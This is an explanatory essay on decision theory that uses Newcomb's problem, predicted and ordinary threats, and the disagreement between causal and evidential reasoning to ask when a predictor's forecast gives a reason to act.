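# How a being that models your choices can give you a reason to act

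## What does it mean for a being to model your choices?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. In most textbook cases, the agent is unsure about things like tomorrow's weather, which have nothing to do with how it decides. Since 1969, philosophers have also argued over cases in which another being, usually called a predictor, forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. By the time you choose, the predictor has already treated you well or badly, depending on what it expected you to do.

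People model one another's choices in a small way. A host who expects you to cancel at the last minute doesn't set a place for you, so you miss dinner because of a prediction. In the philosophical cases, the prediction is very accurate, but the predictor has sent you no message and made no bargain with you, and it may be far away or long dead. You know while you are deciding that it has usually treated people well if they choose one way and not if they choose the other. That looks like a reason to choose the first way, even though nothing you do now can affect the predictor. Philosophers disagree about whether it is one. The same question arises in Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future being that punishes those who did not help to create it.

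### Three ways to forecast a choice

A model is whatever a predictor bases its forecast on. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) allow it to be a mental picture of the agent, a set of notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. What the model contains matters more than how it is stored, and there are roughly three possibilities for its contents.

The predictor may have only a statistic about people like you. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people of your age and profession accept a certain offer. A predictor that forecasts acceptance for all of them is right 99% of the time without learning anything about you in particular, and it forecasts acceptance for you even if you are the one who refuses.

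A predictor with a theory of your character does better. It knows, for example, that you are stubborn or afraid of losing face, and it works out what a person like that will do. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a magazine column that the philosopher Robert Nozick largely wrote, suggests that the being might be a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of human psychology and measures the state of people's brains before predicting their choices. Such predictions do differ from person to person, but they go wrong when something the theory leaves out affects your choice.

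The most thorough predictor simulates your reasoning step by step, starting from the facts you will face. If an argument is going to change your mind at the last minute, it also changes the outcome of the simulation. It is hard to surprise this predictor by thinking harder, because its simulation includes the extra thinking.

These differences determine how closely the forecast follows your choice. If the predictor relies on a bare statistic, it would have treated you the same whichever way you decided, however good its record. An exception is a statistic about a trait that you don't know whether you have, because your choice may then be a clue to which group the predictor put you in. If the predictor runs a good simulation of you, a different decision would have come with a different forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference is one of kind as well as degree. In their view, a predictor's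 forecast depends on what you will decide because the predictor reasons about you, whereas a disease that is correlated with a habit has a "merely statistical" link to your decision and gives you no reason to drop the habit. A detailed enough simulation also raises the possibility that you are the one inside it, which would give you a different kind of reason to act.

### Newcomb's problem and its harmful counterpart

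Nearly all of the debate goes back to one example. You stand in front of two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that you would take both. The predictor has since gone away. You know all this, and you know that the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

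| | Predictor forecast the opaque box alone | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's 99% accuracy must hold for each choice separately. It must correctly foresee the choices of 99 in 100 people who take one box, and of 99 in 100 who take both. Otherwise, the predictor that has only the statistic would qualify. If 99 people in 100 take one box, it could fill the opaque box for everybody and still be right 99% of the time, and anyone who took both would get $1,001,000.

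In his own statement in the column, Nozick gives no percentage and says only that you have "enormous confidence" in the being. He also adds a rule that many later versions drop. The being leaves the second box empty if it predicts that you will let a random event decide for you, so you gain nothing by tossing a coin.

The predictor need not be generous. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow makes the predictor an evil genius who gives you a sealed envelope with a cheque in it and lets you decide whether to pay her £1,000. Several years ago she scanned your brain, and if the scan led her to predict that you would pay, she made the cheque out for £1,000,000. You pay the predictor instead of leaving a box behind, but you still hope for a reward.

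One more change turns the reward into a harm. You have $1,000 in your hand and can pay it to the predictor or keep it. Yesterday the predictor forecast which you would do. If it forecast that you would keep the money, it destroyed $1,000,000 of your savings. Otherwise, it left them alone. You cannot look at your account until you have chosen.

| | Predictor forecast that you would pay | Predictor forecast that you would keep the money |
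|---|---|---|
| You pay | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 |
| You keep the money | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

Each entry is $1,001,000 less than the matching entry in Newcomb's problem, so the gaps between the entries are the same. In both problems, complying costs you $1,000 and the predictor's response is worth $1,000,000 to you. If you care only about the sums, any reason to take one box is also a reason to pay. But the problems differ in why the predictor behaves as it does. A predictor that wants your money may choose its victims, and it has little to gain from targeting people it expects to refuse.

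### Expected utility, and two readings of "if"

Decision theorists determine what you should do in such a case by comparing the expected utilities of your options. Utility is a number for how much you want an outcome. Dollars can stand in for utility if each extra dollar matters to you as much as the last. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

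The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Let passing be worth 100 to him and failing 0, and let the effort of studying cost him 10. Suppose he has an 80% chance of passing if he studies and a 30% chance if he does not. Then:

- Expected utility of studying: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70
- Expected utility of not studying: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30

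So he should study, because studying makes him more likely to pass. He might argue that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or going to fail, but that treats the result as already settled. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, rules out this mistake by requiring that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts. However, "independent" can mean two things, and in Newcomb's problem the states are independent of the acts in one sense but not the other.

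In general form, the expected utility of an act A is the sum, over every possible state S, of

P(S if A) × U(A and S),

where P is a probability and U a utility. For the student the word "if" causes no trouble. Studying helps to bring about a pass, and the fact that he studied would also be evidence of a pass. But evidence and influence can separate. The encyclopedia's example is a coin of unknown bias: when it lands heads, you should become more confident that it will land heads again, although the first toss did nothing to the second. Taking only the opaque box is like that first toss. It is strong evidence that the million is there, and it does nothing to put it there.

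Evidential decision theory interprets "if" in terms of evidence. You ask how likely each state would be if you learned that you had done the act, and you choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. Under the standard version of the theory, you take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

In causal decision theory, "if" concerns what your act influences. You ask what would happen if you did each act, holding fixed everything the act cannot affect, and choose the act with the best effects. The contents of the opaque box are held fixed, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

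### Where the problem came from

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party he called "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). He discussed it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner introduced it to a wide public in his Scientific American column on mathematical games in July 1973, and in March 1974 he gave most of the column to Nozick's answer to the readers. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to try to resolve it, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal reading of "if" in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978, contrasting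 causal decision theory with evidential decision theory. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) records that Nozick returned to the problem in a 1993 book. A later line of work starts from the agent's procedure for deciding, which others can model, instead of from the single act. Yudkowsky and Soares count David Gauthier (1994), Gary Drescher (2006), Wei Dai (2009), Christopher Meacham (2010) and Wolfgang Spohn (2012) among its forerunners. Their own version, functional decision theory, says you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever someone computes it or accurately models it. The article *Newcomb's Problem* gives the same principle for a wider family of "logical" decision theories.

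### No signals from the future

Thirteen of those 148 readers thought the conditions of the problem impossible or inconsistent. Some of them argued that if a being can foresee your decision almost without fail, you are not really choosing. Nozick replied that predicting a decision doesn't imply that earlier events caused it, and that even if earlier events fix every decision, they might do so through laws that nobody could use to compute what comes next. Other readers said they would take both boxes if the predictor made its forecast before they had even heard of the problem, since none of their deliberation could have affected it. But making the forecast that early doesn't make it any less accurate, because a predictor who knows you well enough can foresee reasoning that you have not yet begun.

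Several readers went further and suggested that if anyone could build such a predictor, we might have to admit that causes can work backwards in time. Newcomb saw a difficulty for them in a case where the predictor writes down a whole number and you win the million only if that number is prime. Your choice surely cannot make a number prime. Nozick thought a believer in backward causation could reply that your choice affects which number the predictor wrote down, not whether that number is prime.

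None of the three theories requires your choice to affect the past. The predictor examined your brain, character or way of reasoning, which later produced your choice. Causal decision theorists conclude that your choice cannot affect the forecast. Evidential decision theorists need only assume that a choice can be evidence about the past, as wet pavement is evidence of earlier rain. For functional decision theorists, you and an accurate model of you are like two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure that the other shows the same answer for that sum, even though no signal has passed between them.

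The sentence "if I had chosen differently, the predictor would have forecast differently" sounds like backward causation. *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, an online essay, tries to explain why it isn't. To consider a choice you did not make, you have to imagine a world in which you made it. You could keep the whole past as it was and change only the last moment, but then you are imagining someone who was set to go left all along and goes right for no reason. It is more consistent to imagine a somewhat different past as well, one that leads to the different choice. In that past, the predictor would have examined someone set to go right. Causes still run forwards within the imagined world. A causal decision theorist can accept that such worlds are consistent and still deny that you should compare them when you choose, because you can act only from the past you actually have.

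## How does an ordinary threat give you a reason to act?

An ordinary threat raises no puzzle about affecting the past, because the threatener acts after you do. Suppose a gang tells a shopkeeper that it will smash her windows unless she pays $500 by Friday. New windows would cost her $4,000. She decides whether to pay, the gang finds out what she did, and on Saturday it smashes the windows or leaves them alone. Each step helps to cause the next, so she can protect her windows by paying.

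### When complying is worth the cost

The shopkeeper has a reason to pay if paying lowers her expected damage by more than $500. In general, someone who cares only about the sums should comply when

(chance of punishment if you refuse − chance of punishment if you comply) × harm > cost of complying.

Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the gang will smash the windows if she refuses. She thinks there is still a 5% chance if she pays, because the man who collects the money might keep it for himself. Then (0.40 − 0.05) × $4,000 = $1,400, which is more than $500, so she should pay. Her expected loss is $700 if she pays and $1,600 if she refuses. Now suppose the police start to patrol the street, and the chance of an attack after a refusal falls to 15%. The left-hand side drops to $400, so she should keep her money, although broken windows would cost her as much as before.

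The chance of being punished even after complying matters too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Thomas Schelling describes a game in which a victim who refuses and is punished gets 1. A victim who gives in gets 4 if the threatener then holds back and 0 if the threatener punishes him anyway. Holding back costs the threatener 1, so the victim has no reason to expect it, and the threat alone gives him no reason to give in. The threatener must also promise to hold back, and the victim must believe the promise. Kidnappers face a similar problem. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may sincerely promise to keep quiet, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding.

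The threatener must also be able to tell whether you complied. If the gang couldn't find out who had paid, the two chances in the formula would be equal and the shopkeeper would gain nothing by paying. For this reason, Schelling advises threateners to tie threats to visible deeds rather than intentions. For instance, a threatener may have to penalise people for carrying weapons even if he only cares whether they use them.

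### Why a costly threat may be empty

The shopkeeper has to get her 40% from somewhere. One way is to ask what the gang will want to do on Saturday if she has refused. Suppose it costs the gang $20 to deliver a threat, and smashing the windows would cost it another $300, mostly through the risk of arrest. Leave aside the chance of a mistake, and suppose that both sides know all the figures. The possible courses of events form a small tree:

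- The gang makes no threat: gang $0, shopkeeper $0.
- The gang makes the threat.
  - The shopkeeper pays: gang +$480, shopkeeper −$500.
  - The shopkeeper refuses.
    - The gang smashes the windows: gang −$320, shopkeeper −$4,000.
    - The gang backs down: gang −$20, shopkeeper $0.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay, describes the same order of moves and adds that the threatener first decides how large a threat to make. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post with a tree of this shape, gives the conditions that make the interaction extortion. The threatener must prefer the victim's surrender to every other outcome, and the victim must prefer never being threatened to surrendering. Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than either dropping it or never having made it. The gang and the shopkeeper meet all these conditions.

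Game theorists solve such a tree by backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first. On Saturday, after a refusal, the gang would lose $320 by smashing the windows and $20 by backing down, so it would back down. The shopkeeper can predict this, so she expects to lose nothing by refusing and $500 by paying, and she refuses. The gang can predict her refusal, so it never makes the threat. The size of the threatened harm doesn't affect this reasoning. She would also refuse if the gang threatened to burn the shop down and doing so would cost it even more than smashing the windows.

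A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to carry it out after a refusal, or has bound himself to do so. Schelling uses the word "threat" only for acts that the threatener would rather not perform after a refusal. If you tell a trespasser that you will call the police, Schelling would class that as a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. A warning only has to inform the trespasser of what you would want to do. Telling him that you will shoot him is a threat, and because you would rather not shoot, it needs something that would make you carry it out.

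### Making the threat credible

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a March 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg uses a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He says threats are usually implausible at first, because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off or be irrational. He describes four ways to make them more plausible, all of which can apply to the gang.

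The gang can irrevocably give up its option of backing down. The shopkeeper then has to choose between losing $500 and losing $4,000. She pays, so giving up the option earns the gang $480 instead of nothing, and it never has to smash a window. The gang can also put up money that it would lose by backing down. Smashing the windows costs it $300 more than backing down, so putting up any amount above $300 makes smashing them the better choice.

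The gang can also keep the shopkeeper unsure whether attacking would be rational for it, perhaps by hiding how much it fears arrest. She does better to pay as soon as she thinks the chance of an attack is greater than 12.5%, since 12.5% of $4,000 is $500. Or the gang can seem irrational, or really be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. All of these methods depend on what the victim believes about the threatener's payoffs and risks. Because these beliefs are subjective, Ellsberg concludes that successful blackmail is an art that logic alone cannot teach.

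Schelling gives many examples of people binding themselves. A driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver has to give way. An organisation hands the decision to punish to someone who enjoys punishing, or to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. Such a step works only if the other side learns of it before choosing. If two people bargain by letter, and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, they may both be stuck with incompatible terms.

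Schelling argues that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim, provided that the victim believes it. He attributes to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa the view that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the victim more. A threat to smash an old car with a new one can work, even though the new car is worth more, because an owner of the old car who believes the threat has only to compare his own losses. Schelling does allow that the threatener's losses matter when people make mistakes. The threatener may have to carry out a threat that the victim misunderstands, so the side with less to lose takes less risk by making one. The possibility of error is also a reason to use the smallest threat that will work, or to make a large one smaller by carrying it out only with some probability.

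### Reputation

Concern for its reputation can make a threat credible even when the threatener has no binding commitment to carry it out. Suppose the gang plans to threaten other shops on the same street. If smashing the windows persuades one more shopkeeper to pay, the gang earns another $480, which is more than the extra $300 it costs to smash them. The gang would then rather carry out the threat than back down, so the first shopkeeper has to take it seriously. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because it will have many more accidents to settle and other claimants would notice if it gave way.

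A threatener can build a reputation in small steps. A country that gives aid may not be believed if it threatens to stop all payments, since that would hurt both sides badly. If it instead makes a small cut for each small misuse of funds, it can show early on that it carries out its threats, and the recipient can learn to expect a cut next time.

Reputation can make a threat credible only if people learn what happened and the threatener expects to deal with them again. A gang that is about to leave town permanently has no use for a reputation there. The same problem can undermine earlier threats. If everyone knows which shop will be the last, the gang has no reputation to protect at that shop, so its threat there is empty. The last shopkeeper will refuse whatever the gang did earlier, so the gang gains nothing by carrying out its threat at the second-to-last shop, and the same reasoning applies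 to every shop before that. In practice, people are rarely sure which dealing will be the last or how much the threatener minds carrying out the threat, so a reputation can still form.

### Ordinary threateners forecast too

In the tree, the gang decides whether to make a threat by forecasting the shopkeeper's reply. A threatener who can tell people apart will choose those who are likely to give in. Schelling reports that some motorists in a New York suburb carried a club's membership card. When a policeman stopped a member, the member showed him the card and paid a bribe, and the policeman knew from the card that the motorist would keep quiet. The cards suited the motorists because nobody saw them until after the stop. If the police had been able to recognise members on the road, they could have singled them out and threatened them with tickets.

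For the same reason, people who are expected to refuse may escape threats altogether. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, an online post, treats blackmail as a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In its example, both sides get 0 if there is no blackmail. If the victim gives in to blackmail, the victim loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1. If the victim refuses, both lose 10, so a blackmailer who is sure of a refusal does better to leave the victim alone. The side that commits first and makes this known therefore has the advantage, but if both have committed, both lose 10.

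A government that has never paid a ransom may deter kidnappers in this way. Kidnappers have heard of its earlier refusals and expect another. Refusing again can't undo a kidnapping that has already happened, and the hostage may suffer for it, but it may make the next kidnapping less likely. That benefit is an ordinary effect of refusing, so causal decision theorists can count it too. If the government could pay one ransom in complete secrecy, it would keep its deterrent, and this reason for refusing would disappear.

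Some threateners may be able to see how you decide without knowing anything about your past. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compares this with judging people by reputation. We usually predict how people will act from what they did before, but someone who can see your decision process directly can judge you by what you are going to do in the present encounter, even if it is your first. A plan to cheat then has what Topper calls an "instantaneous reputational cost".

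His example comes from Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to town if you will pay him $1,000 when you get there. You have no money with you, and once you are in town nothing can make you pay. The driver can predict with 70% accuracy whether you will pay, and he leaves you behind if he thinks you won't. You value being left behind at −$1,000,000. A person who will pay has an expected loss of 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,700, while a person who won't has an expected loss of 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000.

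The driver has never met you, so he decides whether to help based on how you come across in the desert. But you pay him only once you reach town, when refusing cannot put you back in the desert. A causal decision theorist therefore refuses, even if he wished in the desert that he could bind himself to pay. Topper follows functional decision theory, which treats the driver's forecast and your later payment as depending on the same decision procedure. On that view you should pay, and you don't need a binding promise, because an accurate predictor can already tell that you will.

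Topper also simulates a population of 10,000 agents who meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. At the start, a third of the agents always defect, a third always cooperate, and a third follow functional decision theory. Agents can't see each other's past play, but each receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. Those who follow functional decision theory cooperate with agents who appear to follow it too and defect against everyone else.

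In the first generation, the functional agents can expect to average 6.8, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. In runs with a weaker signal, the functional agents had the advantage only when the signal was right at least about 65% of the time. When it was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected.

So direct access, even if imperfect, can affect how people treat you when they have no record to go by. But the signal in the simulation indicates your type, which was fixed before the encounter. The results are evidence that being a certain type is beneficial. A causal decision theorist can agree and still point out that an agent gets 3 more by defecting, whatever its partner does.

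### Ordinary and predicted threats compared

In a predicted threat, the threatener responds to a forecast of your choice instead of waiting for the choice itself. For example, the predictor destroys your savings if it forecasts that you will keep your $1,000.

| | Ordinary threat | Predicted threat |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Message, choice, observation, response | Forecast first; the response may come before or after your choice |
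| Channel of communication | The threatener sends you a message | There may be none; you may have to work out the terms yourself |
| What the response tracks | What the threatener observes you do | What the predictor's model implies you will do |
| Does ignorance protect you? | Often, if the threatener knows that you cannot receive the threat | It depends on why the predictor punishes |
| What makes it credible | The threatener's incentives, commitments or reputation | Evidence that the predictor forecasts well and acts on its forecasts |
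| What you can do | Comply, refuse, hide, deceive or bargain | Comply or refuse; anything else must come before the forecast |

The predictor acts before you choose, so you can't judge whether its threat is credible by asking what it will want to do after you keep the $1,000. By then it has already destroyed your savings or spared them. You can still ask why it would destroy anyone's savings, and its record may be your only evidence that it does. A predictor that makes its forecast now but responds only after you have chosen may find, like the gang on Saturday, that it has nothing to gain by punishing you.

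You can deceive an ordinary threatener about what you did. The shopkeeper might hand over an envelope of cut paper and hope that the gang doesn't look inside until she has left town. This trick would probably fail against a predictor that simulates her reasoning, since the simulation would include her plan to cheat. A predictor also makes the formula for complying ambiguous, because the evidential and causal readings of "if" now differ. Refusing the gang is evidence of an attack and helps cause one, but keeping your $1,000 is only evidence that your savings are gone.

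Ignorance can protect you from an ordinary threat. In *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has no reason to torture his prisoner until the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him, which gives Angelo someone to threaten. Schelling observes that she would have been spared the threat if she had never made herself known. But a threatener who doesn't realise that his message never arrived may already have committed himself to punishing you. A predictor can forecast your choice whether or not you have heard of it, so ignorance won't protect you from a predictor that punishes everyone it expects to keep the money. If its aim is to make people pay, however, it gains nothing by threatening those who don't know about it.

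The victim of an ordinary threat has several defences if she acts before the threatener commits himself. Schelling says in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the best is to carry out the forbidden act before anyone makes the threat. She can also commit herself to the act, share the risk with others, as people do through insurance, or seem too obstinate to listen. Once the threatener has committed himself, it does no good to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives". Even if the threat fails, the two sides may still be able to negotiate, since neither wants the punishment to go ahead. With a predictor, you have to bind yourself before the forecast to influence it, and the forecast may come before you know there is anything to defend against. After the forecast, you can only pay or keep the money.

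## What is the argument, and why do causal and evidential reasoning disagree about it?

Once a predictor has made its forecast and acted on it, you can't bargain with it or deceive it. Any reason to comply has to come from the connection between your choice and the forecast. The argument that you have such a reason goes like this:

1. The being responds to its forecast of your choice, and it treats you better if it forecasts that you will comply.
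2. Its forecast tracks your choice, so it is more likely to have forecast compliance if you comply than if you refuse.
3. Its response matters so much more to you than the cost of complying that even an imperfect forecast is good enough.
4. Therefore, you should comply.

Complying means taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, or paying the $1,000 in the harmful version. The argument doesn't depend on why the being responds as it does. Most people who reject the argument accept this description of the situation but deny that the conclusion follows.

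### When complying pays

The third premise leaves open how much more the response has to matter. Let S be the stake, which is the difference to you between the predictor's better response and its worse one, and let c be the cost of complying. Let a be the probability that the predictor forecast compliance if you comply, and b the probability that it forecast compliance if you refuse. If the worse response counts as zero, then:

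- Expected utility of complying: a × S − c
- Expected utility of refusing: b × S

Complying is better when a × S − c is greater than b × S, or in other words when

(a − b) × S > c.

This is the shopkeeper's formula with forecasts in place of attacks.

In Newcomb's problem, S is $1,000,000 and c is $1,000. If the predictor is right about 99% of each kind of person, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01. The left-hand side is then $980,000, which is 980 times the cost. The usual way to present the comparison is to add up what you can expect to carry away:

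- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

In the harmful version, the same two figures are your expected losses, $11,000 if you pay and $990,000 if you keep your money.

The predictor can be far less accurate than this. If it is right with the same probability R about people who comply and people who refuse, then a − b is 2R − 1, and complying is better whenever R is greater than ½ + c/(2S). That threshold is 50.05% for Newcomb's problem, and it rises to 55% if the opaque box's prize is $10,000 instead of $1 million. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that philosophers often set the accuracy at 90% or 95%, although taking one box has the higher expected amount at 51% too. At 60%, the expected amounts are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. Nozick (1969) presumed that everyone would take both boxes at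 that accuracy, but Neal thinks that many people would still take one.

A large enough stake can therefore make up for a very weak forecast. If the response is worth a million times what you give up by acting, a − b only has to be greater than one in a million. But if a and b are equal, no stake is large enough, because the left-hand side is zero.

### The step that causal decision theorists reject

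Causal decision theorists can accept the formula. They disagree about the numbers that belong in it, because they understand "if you comply" differently.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the difference using statisticians' notation for cause and effect. Evidential decision theorists choose the act x with the highest E(U | A = x), the average utility of those who in fact do x. Causal decision theorists choose the act with the highest E(U(x)), the average utility people would get if an outside intervention set their act to x. To calculate E(U(x)), you replace whatever normally determines the act in your model of the situation with x, and leave everything the act doesn't influence unchanged.

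Suppose that half of a large population would take one box and half would take both, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each half. Those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. The predictor fills half of all the opaque boxes. If something then made the whole population take one box, they would average $500,000, and if it made them all take both, they would average $501,000. Evidential reasoning compares the first two averages and favours one box by $979,000. Causal reasoning compares the last two and favours both boxes by $1,000.

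The same holds for a single person. Let p be a causal decision theorist's probability that the million is in the box. The predictor has already acted, so she uses p whichever act she is considering. She expects p × $1,000,000 from one box and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from both. For her, a and b both equal p, so (a − b) × S is zero, which is less than any positive cost. Learning that the predictor is right 99.99% of the time might change p, but not the $1,000 difference.

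She doesn't need to estimate p. If the box is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. One act dominates another when it is better in every possible state, so taking both boxes dominates taking one. Keeping your $1,000 dominates paying in the same way, whether or not the predictor has destroyed your savings.

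The same reasoning would mislead the student deciding whether to study, because studying affects whether he passes. Causal decision theorists conclude that dominance is reliable only when your act doesn't affect the state. Evidential decision theorists think it is reliable only when your act gives no evidence about the state, and taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full.

Nozick illustrated the causal side with a friend who sits behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one. She isn't allowed to speak, but you know she would tell you to take both boxes, whatever she sees. It seems strange to reject the advice of someone who wants what you want and knows more than you do.

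An evidential decision theorist can reply that she would also take both boxes if she could see what the friend sees, but since she can't, her choice is still evidence of what the boxes contain. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2019) dramatises an awkward consequence of this reply in a short play. A visitor called Neutra comes to see Professor Evidentia, who wants Neutra to receive as few electric shocks as possible. A week earlier, a device in the building predicted whether Evidentia would give Neutra a shock at this meeting. If it predicted that she would not, it made sure that Neutra received twenty shocks that week. Evidentia picks up a stun gun to give the shock, because she can then be almost certain that Neutra will have suffered only one in total.

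Neutra remembers what happened last week and tries to say so, but Evidentia covers her own ears. Either answer would convince Evidentia that another shock was pointless, and she would put the gun down. But then the device would probably have foreseen this, and Neutra would have had her twenty shocks. Elga adds in a note that, under evidential decision theory, Evidentia should even inflict a small extra punishment on Neutra if that were the only way to keep her quiet. In such cases, an evidential decision theorist has reason to give something up to remain ignorant of the very thing she cares about.

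Causal decision theorists fare no better in the play. Professor Causey works in a building with unusual electrical outlets, which scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it shocks him if he does and shocks him slightly harder if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't touch it, it gives no shocks and plays a pleasant melody if he does, though nobody has ever heard the melody. Touching the outlet dominates walking past, so Causey touches every one and always gets a shock, while children and first-year students walk past unharmed.

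Most people's first reaction is that both professors are irrational. Elga points out that their situations have the same structure, and that almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both choose badly. He thinks intuition must be wrong about at least one of them. It may mislead us because, for instance, we don't fully believe the descriptions and suspect that Causey is putting his finger into an ordinary outlet. If Elga is right, neither theory's defenders can win just by showing that the other theory gives absurd advice. They also have to explain why that advice is so tempting.

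### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Causey's shocks illustrate the best-known objection to causal decision theory. Suppose a predictor that is right 99% of the time predicts the choices of 100 people who take one box and 100 who take both. On average, these people will do as follows.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people take one box | 99 get $1,000,000 | 1 gets $0 | $990,000 |
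| 100 people take both boxes | 1 gets $1,001,000 | 99 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers can ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed this taunt in the 1970s, and David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, used "Why Ain'cha Rich?" as the title of a 1981 article. He answered that the predictor had reserved its riches for people it expected to choose irrationally. The two-boxers never turned down a million dollars, since almost none of them had a million available to take.

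The table gives this answer some support. Among people with full boxes, a two-boxer gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer, and the same is true among people with empty boxes. One-boxers average more only because the predictor gave them many more of the full boxes. James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, argues similarly that a two-boxer, unlike a one-boxer, makes the best of his situation.

It is also easy to invent a problem in which people who follow a good theory do badly. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) side against causal decision theory, but they concede that people who follow any given theory will earn less than others if the problem rewards following a rival theory. A predictor could pay a million dollars to everyone who believes in causal decision theory, and the payment would not be evidence for or against the theory.

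One-boxers can answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes you will take, not to what you believe. Anyone who is going to take one box, for whatever reason, will probably find it full. The two-boxer says he was unlucky to get an empty box, but the predictor left it empty because it correctly foresaw that he would take both. The two sides agree on what everyone earns, but one-boxers compare people who choose differently, while two-boxers compare what the same person would get from each choice, given what is already in the box.

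Sjölander complains that philosophers often claim one decision theory outperforms another without saying what good performance would be. He proposes judging a theory by how well a population would do if something, such as education or public policy, made all its members follow it. In Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on when people were taught. If everyone learned to take one box before the predictor examined them, about 99% of the boxes would be full. If they learned afterwards, the lessons would fill no boxes and would cost each person $1,000. Causal decision theorists can accept both results, since before the examination they would pay to commit themselves to taking one box.

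### A bet that costs a causal reasoner money

Oesterheld and Conitzer think that "Why ain'cha rich?" hasn't settled the debate because a two-boxer never gives up anything he had. He can foresee that his opaque box will be empty, so he wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to take part. They therefore look for a case in which he could leave without losing anything but chooses to lose money instead.

A seller offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. For example, if she expected him to buy the left box, she put $3 in the right one, and if she expected him to buy nothing, she put $3 in both. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is 75% accurate.

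Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the money. His expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.25. An evidential decision theorist would therefore buy nothing.

A causal decision theorist holds the forecast fixed. Whatever the seller forecast, she put money in at least one of the two boxes. His probabilities that each box contains money must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box and $0 by buying nothing, so he buys a box. Once he has bought it, he can see that it is probably empty, and he regrets his choice.

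The seller can make money this way with any accuracy above chance, not just 75%, if she chooses a suitable prize. Suppose she is right only 55% of the time and puts $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills. The causal buyer still expects a profit of at least $0.05, from 0.5 × $2.10 − $1. But he loses $0.055 on average, because the box he picks is full only 45% of the time.

A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay her $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he knows that on Tuesday he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

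One reply is that a buyer can make himself unpredictable. If he picks a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't foresee, the box he picks contains $3 half the time, and he makes $0.50 on average. But few people are that hard to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller who knew its code could predict its choice perfectly. A seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she saw one. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a causal buyer would stop doing it.

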